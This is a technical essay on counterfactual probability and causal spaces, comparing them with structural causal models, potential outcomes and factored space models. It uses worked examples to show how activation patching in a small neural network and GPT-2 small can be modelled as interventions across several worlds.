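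| Factual toss | Counterfactual toss | Probability in independent worlds | Probability in synchronised worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both cases, the coin is fair in each world. Knowing how it landed in one world gives no information about the other if the worlds are independent, but determines how it landed in the other if they are synchronised. Formally, two worlds are synchronised if every event in one coincides with some event in the other, except with probability 0. The two events need not have the same description. If the coin always landed opposite ways, heads in the factual world would coincide with tails in the counterfactual world, and the worlds would still be synchronised. Base and source bits that always differ are synchronised in the same way.

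Many cases lie between these extremes. In another of their examples, patients with a certain disease survive 90% of the time in each world. 89% survive in both worlds, 9% die in both, 1% survive only in the factual world, and 1% survive only in the counterfactual one. A patient who survives in one world therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving in the other. The patient's underlying health is the same in both worlds, but some of the luck differs. The two worlds can also have different probabilities. In a variant, the health system has collapsed in the counterfactual world, and only 60.1% of patients survive there. Two thirds of the patients who survive in the factual world also survive in the counterfactual one.

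Worlds can also be synchronised under some conditions and not others. Suppose an astronomer looks for a star in both worlds through the same telescope, which has a one in five chance of being broken, while the weather in one world is independent of the weather in the other. A working telescope always shows the star on a clear night and shows it a quarter of the time on an overcast night. If both skies are clear, the astronomer sees the star in both worlds or in neither. If one is overcast, the astronomer may see it in only one. The finished model has no variable for the telescope, which affects only the joint probabilities. A modeller can thus specify how much two worlds share without specifying what they share, whereas in an SCM the worlds always share all of the noise.

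### The student who skipped the revision class

In the main example of Park and colleagues, each world has two components: whether a student attends a revision class, and whether the student then passes an exam. If nobody interferes, 64% of students attend and 62% pass. The pass rate is 67% among those who attend and 53% among those who don't.

The probability that a student skips the class and fails is 0.17. The table shows how different suppositions divide this 0.17 among the four things that could happen to the same student in the other world.

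| Supposition about the other world | Attends, passes | Attends, fails | Skips, passes | Skips, fails | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03/0.17 ≈ 0.176 |
| We observe that the student attends | 0.01 | 0.04 | – | – | 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 |
| Somebody forces the student to attend | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.04/0.17 ≈ 0.24 |
| Somebody keeps the student away | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03/0.17 ≈ 0.176 |

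All these chances are far below the general pass rate of 62%, because the student's ability and the difficulty of the exam are the same in both worlds. A counterfactual probability space is enough to calculate the chances when nobody interferes, with or without the observation. Calculating the chances when the student is forced to attend or to stay away requires kernels.

Observing that the student attends means keeping only the cases in which this student goes voluntarily, which account for 0.05 of the 0.17. Forcing the student to attend keeps all the cases and changes what happens in them. Forcing gives the higher chance here but the lower one over all students, since 67% of voluntary attenders pass but only 64% of students would if everyone were forced to attend. Park and colleagues invented these figures, and their axioms allow either chance to be the higher one. The effect of forced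 attendance doesn't follow from the observational table, so a modeller has to supply it separately.

An ordinary SCM can't distinguish these suppositions in the same way. Its worlds share all their noise, so without an intervention, the other world is an exact copy of the factual one. The student would certainly skip the class and fail there too, so observing this student in the class would be impossible.

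Forcing something that already happened can also change the probabilities in a counterfactual space. A student who attended and passed in one world has an 88% chance of passing in the other if nobody interferes, and a 91% chance if somebody forces them to attend. In an SCM, the two chances would be equal by the consistency rule, because the student attended anyway. They differ here because, without interference, the student has only an 84% chance of attending in the other world.

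### No causal effects between worlds

A counterfactual causal space is a causal space whose components belong to different worlds. The revision example has four components, a class and an exam in each of two worlds. The kernels must obey the two axioms for causal spaces and a further one, which bans causal effects from one world on another. For an event B that concerns only the counterfactual world,

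K_S(s, B) = K_S′(s′, B),

where S′ contains the components of S that belong to the counterfactual world and s′ is their setting. The same holds with the worlds swapped. Anyone calculating the probability of an event in one world can therefore ignore whatever happens to be forced in the other.

Forcing attendance in the counterfactual world, for instance, raises the pass rate there from 62% to 64% but doesn't change the factual probabilities. The ban also covers dormant effects, so if somebody forces attendance in both worlds, the pass rate in each must be 64%, the same as if attendance had been forced in that world alone.

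The axiom applies only to events within a single world, so it doesn't cover an event such as "the student passes in both worlds". Forcing attendance in one world raises the probability of that event from 0.54 to 0.55. Under the kernels, an intervention in one world can therefore change the joint probability of events across the two worlds, even though it can't change the probability of any event within the other world.

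An intervention in one world can still have a conditional effect in another. Among students who pass in the factual world, the chance of passing in the counterfactual world is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87. Forcing everyone to attend in the factual world changes this to 0.55/0.64, or about 0.86. The overall pass rate in the counterfactual world remains 62%, as the axiom requires. But the intervention changes which students pass in the factual world, so a factual pass is slightly weaker evidence of a counterfactual pass.

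The reason is clearer under a more drastic intervention, in which the examiners pass everybody in the factual world. A factual pass is then no evidence of ability, so the chance of passing in the counterfactual world, given a factual pass, drops from 0.87 to 0.62. This follows from the axioms without any further kernels, because conditioning on a factual pass now excludes nobody and the overall pass rate in the counterfactual world is still 0.62. The intervention lowers the conditional probability by changing which students the condition selects, without making any student do worse in the counterfactual world.

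Such an effect requires conditioning on an event that involves the world where the intervention takes place. Park and colleagues prove that intervening only in the factual world has no effect on any counterfactual probability if we condition only on a counterfactual event.

An experimenter who intervenes in both worlds can also create a dependence between them. If the experimenter tosses a third coin and sets the two independent coins to match it, the distribution Q gives probability one half to two heads and one half to two tails. The worlds were independent before and are now synchronised, although neither affects the other. The theorem about when independent worlds stay independent under an intervention therefore has a condition on Q as well as on the kernels. With two runs of a neural network, Q can represent how the researcher pairs the inputs.

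### More worlds and older frameworks

For N worlds, each outcome is a list of N entries, and no world may have a causal effect on any other. With N = 1, the definitions reduce to ordinary probability spaces and causal spaces.

This generality makes a full specification large. In the revision example, each of the four components can be left alone or forced to one of two values, so it takes 3⁴ = 81 tables with 16 probabilities each. Park and colleagues print four of these tables. A third world would bring the number to 729 tables with 64 probabilities each. The axioms determine some of the entries, but writing out the rest by hand would be impractical for a realistic system. Park and colleagues expect older frameworks to remain useful as compact ways of specifying a counterfactual space, much as a mean and a variance specify a normal distribution, and they give a construction for each framework.

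To turn an SCM into a counterfactual causal space, one draws the noise u once and solves two copies of the model with it. The measure is the distribution of the resulting pairs of solutions. One obtains the kernels in the same way, but makes the required replacements in each copy before solving, so the kernels' probabilities follow Pearl's shared-noise rule.

In a backtracking SCM, the two copies have separate noise values u and u\*, drawn from a joint distribution that the modeller chooses. Nobody intervenes in either copy, so there are no kernels and the result is a counterfactual probability space. If u\* always equals u, the worlds are synchronised, as in an ordinary SCM.

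The potential outcomes framework, which is common in economics and medicine, describes each person by the outcomes they would have under each possible treatment. The corresponding space has one world for each treatment and one for what researchers observed, so a binary treatment gives three worlds. Drawing a person at random determines the values in every world. This construction needs no kernels either, because the framework treats the result of each intervention as another variable with a fixed distribution.

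The reverse translation isn't always possible. Suppose all students skip a class if they know they will pass regardless. Forcing either attendance or the exam result then changes the other. A single counterfactual causal space can represent both effects, but an SCM without loops can't. Park and colleagues also object to the assumption that the variables in an SCM never affect its noise. An economist's model of supply and demand, for example, will inevitably omit some variables that affect supply and demand and are also affected by them.

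### Two separate additions or three rungs

Pearl's ladder puts counterfactuals on the top rung, above interventions, and anyone who can answer the questions on one rung can answer those on the rungs below. Park and colleagues reply that people often wonder about alternatives in which nobody intervenes, such as whether a student who passed an exam would pass again if they retook it. They therefore treat interventions and counterfactuals as independent, so a modeller can add either to a probability space without the other.

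| | One world | Several worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Without kernels** | Probability space | Counterfactual probability space |
| **With kernels** | Causal space | Counterfactual causal space |

They direct this argument at Pearl's (2000) claim, in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, that structural equations provide the basis for "a complete mathematical theory of counterfactuals". In their view, a complete theory would also have to cover worlds that are less alike than two solutions of an SCM with the same noise.

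Work within Pearl's framework gives Park and colleagues some support. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) uses the example of estimating how many patients who died untreated would have recovered with treatment. This combines the original model with one in which everyone gets the treatment. According to the paper, combining models in this way is the key difference between the top rung of Pearl's ladder and the rung below, where an event can involve only one version of the mechanisms. Park and colleagues also consider several worlds at once, but they do not require an intervention to separate the worlds.

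However, the independence they establish is a matter of definition. A joint distribution over two sisters' exam results could have exactly the same form as one over a single student's results in two worlds, and only the modeller's interpretation makes the second a counterfactual. An SCM, in contrast, explains the connection between the two worlds by giving them the same noise and mechanisms. A defender of the ladder could say that Park and colleagues have described the form of counterfactual probabilities without explaining what makes them true.

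Their definitions also do not determine when one event caused another. If the student who skipped the class and failed had been forced to attend, their chance of passing would have risen from 0.18 to 0.24, but this does not imply that skipping the class caused the failure. Park and colleagues regard whether it did as a different question that requires further assumptions about how observed events relate to interventions.

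### Testing claims about two worlds

Statisticians have long disagreed over questions about the cause of a particular event. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can ever observe what would have happened otherwise or check assumptions about it, even though researchers' conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains the objection with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs to compare the risk of diabetes with and without it, and trials can estimate each risk separately. A woman who took the drug and became ill wants to know whether she would have stayed healthy without it. The answer depends on the coupling between her outcomes with and without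 the drug, which even a randomised trial can't measure.

Their reasoning leaves a wide range of possible answers for the revision class. Suppose a school randomly assigns students to attend or stay away, and 64% of those who attend pass, compared with 60% of those who stay away. The share of students who would pass if they attended and fail if they didn't must be at least 4%, the difference between the two rates, and at most 40%, because only 40% of students fail without the class. If a student was assigned to the class and passed, the probability that the class made the difference is therefore between 0.04/0.64, about 6%, and 0.40/0.64, about 63%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, but measuring something else about the students, such as their earlier grades, might.

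An assumption can replace the missing evidence. If the class never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have passed, the share is exactly 4%. This assumption is called monotonicity, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives it as an example of what is needed to determine such a probability. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which is about choosing the most informative studies, lists the cross-world probability alongside possible trials but labels it an assumption, with a cost for committing to it.

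Pearl replied to Dawid that such claims are testable. He reads the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache as a prediction about later headaches. Provided that people's characteristics stay the same, researchers can check whether those whom aspirin seems to have helped once benefit more than average the next time. Pearl compared banning untestable terms to banning division in order to avoid dividing by zero.

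Dawid and Musio, however, think that a person's potential outcomes usually vary from one occasion to the next. If so, a later headache is evidence about how the person tends to respond to aspirin, but doesn't establish what would have happened to the earlier one. In the language of counterfactual spaces, the two headaches share some information without being synchronised. Repeated trials measure how much information they share, but not how much either shares with the same headache left untreated.

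Park and colleagues concede that nobody can validate counterfactuals empirically without assumptions, and that many causal questions don't require them. They still think such a basic part of human thought deserves axioms. They describe Dawid as seeing no point in a theory of counterfactuals, but his later position is milder. Dawid and Musio conclude that something like parallel worlds seems unavoidable for questions about what caused a particular outcome. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says it "annoys" him that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals.

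The new axioms still don't determine which joint distribution to choose. In the revision example, they are compatible with every answer from 4% to 40%. Dawid and Musio call the decision about what the worlds have in common "a matter of imagination rather than science". Several US states sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs that resulted from hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had published what they knew, more people would have given up smoking and lived longer, which might have made their healthcare more expensive. The lawsuits seem to require a comparison instead with a world in which people are healthier but live no longer than they actually did. Dawid and Musio doubt that an SCM could accommodate this. A counterfactual space can, since a modeller may give each person the same lifetime in both worlds and let their health differ, but the mathematics provides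 no reason to prefer that pair of worlds to another.

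## Representing an interchange intervention in a counterfactual space

A counterfactual space can contain any number of worlds with any coupling between them, so it should be able to represent a patching experiment. The 2026 paper by Park and colleagues does not attempt this. It cites Geiger and colleagues' paper on causal abstraction only in passing, in its conclusion.

As of December 2026, nobody else seems to have published such a construction either. The post *comparing across possible worlds* recommends counterfactual spaces for interchange interventions, but its experiments are ordinary patches on a small network. The closest application is in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, which considers language models as one of its motivating cases. A single token, the unit of text that such a model reads, usually means too little to support an interesting causal question,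 so the paper considers events, such as the output being about sports. The prompt trivially affects whether this happens, so the useful question is which prompts do. Effects can also depend on context. An instruction to answer in a politically neutral tone will change the output a lot if the rest of the prompt is about politics, and very little otherwise. These examples concern the model's input and output text, not its activations.

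The construction below comes from none of these works. It applies the published definitions to the example network.

### Three worlds for the example network

We need one world for each run. World 1 is for the source run, world 2 for the base run and world 3 for the patched run. Each world has the components A, Z, S and Y, so an outcome is a list of twelve bits.

When nobody interferes, let a separate fair coin choose the input in each world. (Any other choice would do, because the experiment will force all three inputs.) To obtain the kernels, we hold the forced components at their settings and solve the network's equations in each world separately. The patch requires only the kernel for forcing A₁, A₂, A₃ and Z₃. Once these four are set, nothing is left to chance, so the kernel gives probability 1 to a single outcome:

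Z₁ = S₁ = A₁,  Y₁ = 1;

Z₂ = S₂ = A₂,  Y₂ = 1;

S₃ = A₃,  Y₃ = 1 − |Z₃ − A₃|.

Four bits have sixteen possible settings, and the researcher's distribution Q determines how often each occurs. The patched input has to equal the base input, and the patched Z has to equal the source run's Z, which in this network is simply the source input. For a base a and a source a′, we therefore let

Q(A₁ = a′, A₂ = a, A₃ = a, Z₃ = a′) = P(a, a′),

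where P(a, a′) is the probability of the pair. The other twelve settings get probability 0. Each row of the table is one of the four remaining outcomes, with the values in the order A, Z, S, Y.

| Base a | Source a′ | World 1 (source run) | World 2 (base run) | World 3 (patched run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
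| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Averaging the kernel over Q gives the probability that the patched output is 1:

P′(Y₃ = 1) = P(0, 0) + P(1, 1).

This is the probability that the base and source bits agree. It is 1 if they always agree, 1/2 if they are independent fair bits and 0 if they always differ, as in the direct calculation earlier.

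The space also lets us state what makes this intervention an interchange. After the intervention, the events A₃ = A₂ and Z₃ = Z₁ both have probability 1. Each event involves two worlds, so the submodel for do(A = 1, Z = 0) can't express either of them.

The axioms don't enforce these two conditions. If Q set Z₃ by tossing a coin, the result would still be a valid counterfactual causal space, but the intervention would not be an interchange. To specify the right Q, a researcher must know what value Z takes on each source input. These values are obvious in the example network, but in a trained network Z might be a list of thousands of numbers, and the only way to find them is to run the network on the source. Q therefore contains some results of the network's computation as well as the researcher's choice of pairs.

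### No mechanism does the copying

The kernel covers all sixteen settings, including those in which Z₃ differs from Z₁. If the source input is 0 and someone sets Z₃ to 1, the kernel gives the resulting output, just as it does when Z₃ is a copy of Z₁. Z₃ matches Z₁ in every patched run only because Q never produces a setting in which they differ.

This is true of forced components in general. Park and colleagues use a definition of causal independence from *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024). Two events are causally independent under a given kernel if, for every setting, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Events about forced components in different worlds always meet this condition because the setting fixes each probability at 0 or 1, so any connection between those components has to come from Q.

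The copying cannot be built into a mechanism, because causal effects between worlds are banned. If it were built in, forcing the source input A₁ to 1 would make Z₃ equal to 1, and forcing it to 0 would make Z₃ equal to 0. But the ban requires the probability of Z₃ = 1 to keep its original value under both interventions, so that value would have to be both 1 and 0.

### Changing the source afterwards

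The difference matters if someone asks what the patched outputs would have been with another source prompt. In the space, this is a second intervention, which forces A₁ again after the patch. By the formula that Park and colleagues give for kernels after an intervention, the component that somebody forces again takes its new value, and the other forced components keep the distribution that Q gave them. For a new source input of 1, the probability of an event B is

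K′(A₁ = 1, B) = Σ Q(a₂, a₃, z₃) · K(1, a₂, a₃, z₃; B).

The sum runs over the values of A₂, A₃ and Z₃, and the new source input does not appear in the first factor. Z₃ therefore keeps the value it had before.

In the coupling where the bits always differ, half of the patched runs have base 1 and Z₃ = 0, and the other half have base 0 and Z₃ = 1. Forcing the source input to 1 changes the source run in the first half, but Z₃ and the patched output both remain 0 there. If a researcher instead repeated the patch with a source input of 1, the patch would write a 1 into Z₃, and the output on base 1 would be 1.

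| How the original bits were paired | Probability that Y₃ = 1 in the original experiment | After forcing A₁ = 1 in the space | After repeating the patch with source input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always differ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the last two columns match only on average. A run with base 1 and an original source of 0 still has output 0 in the space, whereas repeating the patch changes the output to 1. In all three rows, forcing A₁ lowers the probability that Z₃ equals Z₁ from 1 to 1/2, because Q produced pairs in which the two were equal and the intervention can change one without changing the other.

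Observing the source input gives a different answer. All the original runs with a source input of 1 have Z₃ = 1. Park and colleagues (2023) proved that, after an intervention, observing a component and forcing it give the same answer if the intervention drew that component independently of everything else it forced. Copying violates this condition even when base and source are independent, because Q always gives A₁ and Z₃ the same value.

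One can still get the right answer from the space by writing a new Q over all four components, because a later intervention overwrites an earlier one if it covers the same components. But writing the new Q requires knowing that Z₃ is supposed to follow the source, and the space does not contain this information because it records a set of swaps without the rule that produced them.

The 2023 paper's broader definition of an intervention can store the rule. In addition to Q, the experimenter supplies internal kernels, which specify how the forced components respond if somebody later forces some of them again. For the patch, the internal kernel for A₁ could set Z₃ to the new source input and draw the base from a fair coin. The original experiment would give the same results, but forcing A₁ = 1 would now give the 1/2 in the last column.

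However, the source input would then have a causal effect on the patched run, so the result would be a causal space but no longer a counterfactual one. Park and colleagues point out that internal kernels can create new causal effects in this way. The 2026 definition excludes internal kernels, and Park and colleagues prove that the ban then holds after every intervention. A counterfactual causal space therefore cannot include the copying rule.

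### One causal model of all three runs

An ordinary SCM can store the rule if it treats the three runs as parts of one world. The two-run model described earlier needs only a base run and a variable C, which holds the pair of inputs that the researcher has chosen:

A₁ = the source input in C,  Z₁ = A₁,  S₁ = A₁;

A₂ = the base input in C,  Z₂ = A₂,  S₂ = A₂;

A₃ = A₂,  Z₃ = Z₁,  S₃ = A₃.

In each run, Y = 1 − |Z − S|. The distribution of C is the coupling, so this model also gives 1, 1/2 and 0 for the three experiments. But here the copying is a mechanism, Z₃ = Z₁, so forcing A₁ to 1 makes both Z₁ and Z₃ equal 1. The patched output then equals the base input, which is 1 half of the time under every coupling. Forcing a new base input also changes the patched input in this model, because A₃ = A₂, but would not change it in the counterfactual space.

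This model is closer to what happens on the computer. The source run comes first, the program stores its value of Z, and the patched run reads that value from memory. If the source run had gone differently, the patched run would have too. The ban on effects between worlds makes sense for a student who might have attended a class, since nothing the student does in one world can change what happens in the other. But three runs on the same machine all take place, so they are not alternatives to one another in this sense.

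A defender of the counterfactual reading could reply that the source run is only a way to find a value. "Had Z been what it is on input 0" is a claim about how the network responds to that value, and the response is the same wherever the value came from. On that view, the ban is appropriate, and the memory transfer is a detail of the experimental procedure. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the network does with the patched value. It does not help with questions about the procedure itself, such as how the results would change with other prompts, because the answer depends on the rule.

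The three-run model can be represented as both an SCM and a causal space, because Park and colleagues show how to convert an SCM without loops into a causal space. The copying rule remains valid after the conversion because an ordinary causal space doesn't ban it; the ban applies only when the runs are declared to be separate worlds.

### What the extra worlds are worth

The average patched output alone requires only one world, not three. In a causal space with a single world containing A, Z, S and Y, an experimenter can force A and Z together, drawing their values from a joint distribution. If that distribution is the coupling, the probability that Y = 1 is again 1, 1/2 or 0. The independent coin failed earlier because its outcome did not depend on the input, and a joint distribution adds that dependence without a second world.

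The other worlds become useful when a claim compares runs. In the example network, the patched run reveals both inputs, since A₃ is the base and Z₃ is the source. Most components keep less information than that. In the handcrafted network for comparing pairs of shapes, the four units for the second pair are all 0 for any two matching shapes. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and we copy those four units from either of two sources:

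| Source | Answer on the source | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True |
| pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle | True | True |

Both patches insert the same numbers and produce identical patched runs, but the network gives the source's answer only in the second case. A common measure of success is how often a patch makes a network give the source's answer, and the patched runs alone are not enough to calculate it.

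Adding a fourth world, with the patch in the opposite direction, lets us ask how often noising and denoising have effects of opposite signs on the same pair of prompts. In the example network, this happens whenever the two bits differ, which is in none, half or all of the pairs under the three couplings. Separate averages for noising and denoising don't determine this fraction. For the name mover L9H6 in GPT-2 small, the average effect was positive for denoising and negative for noising, but this doesn't show how many of the 1,000 prompt pairs had effects of opposite signs.

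A counterfactual space handles all these questions in the same way. It also makes the pairing part of the claim, because P′ is undefined until someone specifies Q. An average reported without its pairing rule would be visibly incomplete. The three-run SCM can handle the same questions, though, and it needs a distribution for C just as the space needs Q.

The space is also much larger than the SCM, which consists of about a dozen short equations. The space's twelve components have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, each with its own kernel. If we treated each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small as a component, three worlds would contain 432 components, with about 10¹³⁰ subsets. The network's code already determines these kernels, so a researcher can compute a particular entry by running the network with the corresponding values forced. An ordinary patching experiment requires the same runs, so the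 formalism does not save any computation or make a new measurement possible.

The probability measure also has little to describe, because only the choice of inputs and interventions can be random in a deterministic network. After a patching experiment, the measure is equivalent to a table with one row for each pair of prompts. Each row contains the values from each run and a weight for how often the pair occurs. In the example network with two fair input bits, the probability that the bits agree determines all the weights.

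Park and colleagues expect the older frameworks to be much more useful than causal spaces wherever both apply, mainly because the older frameworks are easier to interpret. Both apply to patching a deterministic network. If a researcher publishes the prompt pairs (or the rule for drawing them) and the patched component, readers can construct Q.

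## Determinism and the choice of variables

The post *comparing across possible worlds* makes three further objections to SCMs as models of neural networks. Networks are deterministic, which breaks the usual link between a causal graph and statistical independence. Researchers must choose a graph's variables in advance, but nobody knows which parts of a language model are meaningful. Most SCMs also exclude loops. How much these objections matter depends on whether researchers have to infer the graph from data, as in most sciences, or already have the equations.

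### From a graph to independence

A causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. For the example network, the arrows are A → Z, A → S, Z → Y and S → Y.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines two conditions that connect such a graph to data. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know the values of a variable's parents, only the variables it influences can give us further information about it. Faithfulness, the converse, requires that every independence in the data follow from the graph.

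"Follows from the graph" means d-separation. To check it, we list all the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Conditioning on a set of variables (looking only at cases in which they have certain values) blocks a path in either of these situations:

- The set contains a variable on the path where the arrows do not meet head to head. For example, conditioning on A blocks Z ← A → S.
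- Two arrows on the path do meet head to head, and the set contains neither the variable where they meet nor anything downstream of it. For example, Z → Y ← S is blocked unless we condition on Y.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Given the Markov condition, d-separated variables are independent. Faithfulness is the converse condition, that independent variables are d-separated.

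According to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), traditional methods for discovering a graph from data typically rely on faithfulness. As *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes, two variables have an arrow between them exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. So if the data are faithful, an algorithm can start by connecting every pair of variables, then delete the connection between two variables whenever it finds that they are independent conditional on some set of the others.

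### Three copies of one bit

Suppose a fair coin chooses the input of the example network, and we know that S is 0. Then A and Z are both 0. Neither can vary, so neither gives any information about the other. A and Z are therefore independent given S, even though Z copies A. Likewise, A and S are independent given Z, and Z and S are independent given A. Only the last of these independences follows from the graph.

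No other graph would do better. Each pair becomes independent given the third variable, so a faithful graph cannot have any arrows between A, Z and S. But a graph without arrows implies that the three variables are independent, whereas they are always equal.

The output Y violates faithfulness in another way. It is always 1, so it is independent of Z and S despite the arrows from both. When A changes, the effects through Z and S cancel exactly. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the linear version, in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects add up to 0. A discovery algorithm that tried every possible conditioning set would delete all four arrows of the example network.

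Such failures have probability 0 if we choose the probabilities in a graph of yes-or-no variables at random, but *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* points out that deterministic variables, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, often cause them in practice. In a chain A → B → C where A determines B, conditioning on A makes B constant and therefore independent of C. Every feedforward network contains such chains, since its input determines all its layers.

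Treating groups of variables as single vectors can help in other sciences. Neighbouring points on a climate grid, for instance, nearly determine one another. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that this can violate faithfulness among the points but not among the vectors they form. Grouping a network's units into layers doesn't solve the problem, because the input determines whole layers too.

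These failures would mislead someone who recorded activations on many prompts and tried to infer the connections from correlations. They don't affect do(Z = 0), which replaces one equation and requires no independence test. The equations also determine the arrows, and someone without the equations could still find the example network's arrows by experiment. Forcing A changes how often Z and S are 1. Forcing either Z or S changes how often Y is 1 but doesn't affect the other or A.

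### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a structure that can represent deterministic relationships, so that one model can describe a system at several levels of detail, such as a gas in terms of both its temperature and the energy of each particle. The particles' energies determine the temperature, so a graph containing both would generally be unfaithful. Causal abstraction instead gives each level its own model and connects the models with a translation.

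A variant of the example network with two independent input bits, A and B, shows how this works. Z copies A, S copies B, and Y is still 1 exactly when Z equals S.

1. **Factors.** The set of outcomes is a product of smaller sets, called factors, each of which acts as a separate source of randomness. The factors here are the bits A and B, so there are four outcomes. A probability distribution factorises if the factors are independent, P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b). Each bit may be biased.
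2. **Variables.** Any function of the outcome is a variable. Z, S, Y and even Z + S all have the same status, whereas a graph covers only the variables that someone has drawn.
3. **Histories.** The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of Z is {A}, that of S is {B}, and that of Y is {A, B}.
4. **Structural independence.** Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.

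Z and Y are structurally dependent because they share the factor A. If both bits are fair, they are still statistically independent, because Y matches Z half of the time whether Z is 0 or 1. This independence is a coincidence that requires B to be exactly fair. If B is 1 with probability 0.51, then Y is 1 with probability 0.51 when Z is 1 and 0.49 when Z is 0.

Conditioning can change a history. Suppose we learn that Y is 1, which leaves the outcomes 00 and 11. A still determines Z, but A and B now determine each other. The definition requires a history to include every factor that the condition ties to the factors already in it, so the history of Z grows to {A, B}. If we instead learn the value of A, then Z is constant and its history is empty.

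| Variables | History of the first | History of the second | Structurally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z and S | {A} | {B} | Yes |
| Z and Y | {A} | {A, B} | No |
| Z and S, given Y | {A, B} | {A, B} | No |
| Z and Y, given A | empty | {B} | Yes |

In the first three rows, d-separation gives the same answers. It fails in the last row because the graph has an arrow from Z to Y, and no conditioning can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow.

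The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given the third under every distribution that factorises. Structural independence intuitively implies statistical independence, because variables that depend on separate, independent sources can't carry information about each other. The converse means that any independence that holds under every such distribution has a basis in the histories. It is enough to check all the factorising distributions close to any one of them, because independence amounts to polynomial equations in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is 0 throughout a small region is 0 everywhere.

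### Patches in a factored space

The 2024 paper defines no interventions, so its framework can't express a patch without an addition. For instance, the original example network has one factor, A, and two outcomes. Given S, the variables A and Z are constant and have empty histories, so the model correctly classes them as independent. But Z equals A in both outcomes, so neither is the patched run in which A is 1 and Z is 0.

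The independences don't determine how patching Z affects the output. Imagine a second network with the same A, Z and S, but with an output unit that always returns 1 without comparing anything. Y would again be constant, so the factored space model would be identical. But patching Z would never change this network's output, whereas it changes the example network's output whenever the two inputs differ.

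Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a factored space from a graph, and this version contains more of the information needed to compute a patched run. It has one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. The example network would have nine factors: one for A, two for Z, two for S and four for Y. One of Y's four factors holds the output for Z = 0 and S = 1, which is the value we worked out by hand for the patched run.

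However, structural independence in this larger space must hold under every distribution over the nine factors, including ones in which Z ignores A or copies it unreliably. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for the variables in the graph, structural independence in such a space coincides with d-separation, so A and Z are once again dependent given S. For this network, the space with one factor has the right independences but contains no patched run, and moving to nine factors adds the responses to patches but loses the independence of A and Z given S.

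If the mechanisms are noisy, using the larger space also commits the modeller to a particular coupling between worlds. In Balke and Pearl's party example, that space treats whether Bob would come with Ann there and whether he would come without her as separate, independent factors. The probability that he would have come tonight if Ann had come is then 90%, but the example's percentages alone are consistent with other answers.

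### Effects on events

The complaint about choosing variables is more serious for patching. Suppose a researcher treats each neuron as a variable, but the network spreads every concept over many neurons. Copying one neuron's activation then replaces parts of several concepts, and a faithful graph over the same neurons would not prevent this.

The post recommends causal spaces because they allow effects on events. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* illustrates this with travel insurance that costs 30 Swiss francs and covers an accident bill of 1,000. Without interference, a traveller has to pay 1,000 francs with probability 0.625%. The probability falls to 0 if somebody makes the traveller buy insurance and rises to 1.5% if somebody prevents it. Forced insurance also raises the average payment by 8.45 francs, so an analysis of the average alone would miss the protection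 against the large bill.

An effect is always measured against the probability without intervention, so its size depends on what normally happens. In the paper's language-model example, a prompt that asks for a politically progressive tone has a large effect on whether the output is progressive but hardly any on whether it is conservative, because few prompts lead to political text of any kind. Compared only with prompts that ask for political text, the same prompt would make a conservative output much less likely.

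*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* contrasts this approach with causal abstraction, which requires a map from activations to high-level variables. Working with events requires neither this map nor a second model, though someone must still decide which texts count as political.

This freedom applies to the effect more than to the cause. Park and colleagues define causal kernels only for forcing whole components, and the modeller chooses the components in advance. When the cause is a prompt, one can simply force the entire prompt. Hidden activity is harder. In the earlier network whose hidden units hold two bits rotated by 20 degrees, "the first rotated coordinate is 1" is a legitimate event, and we can ask how the input affects it. But consider two ways of making it true:

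| First rotated coordinate | Second rotated coordinate | H₁ | H₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | false |

What the network would do if the first coordinate were 1 depends on the second coordinate, so someone has to specify that coordinate's value or a distribution over its values.

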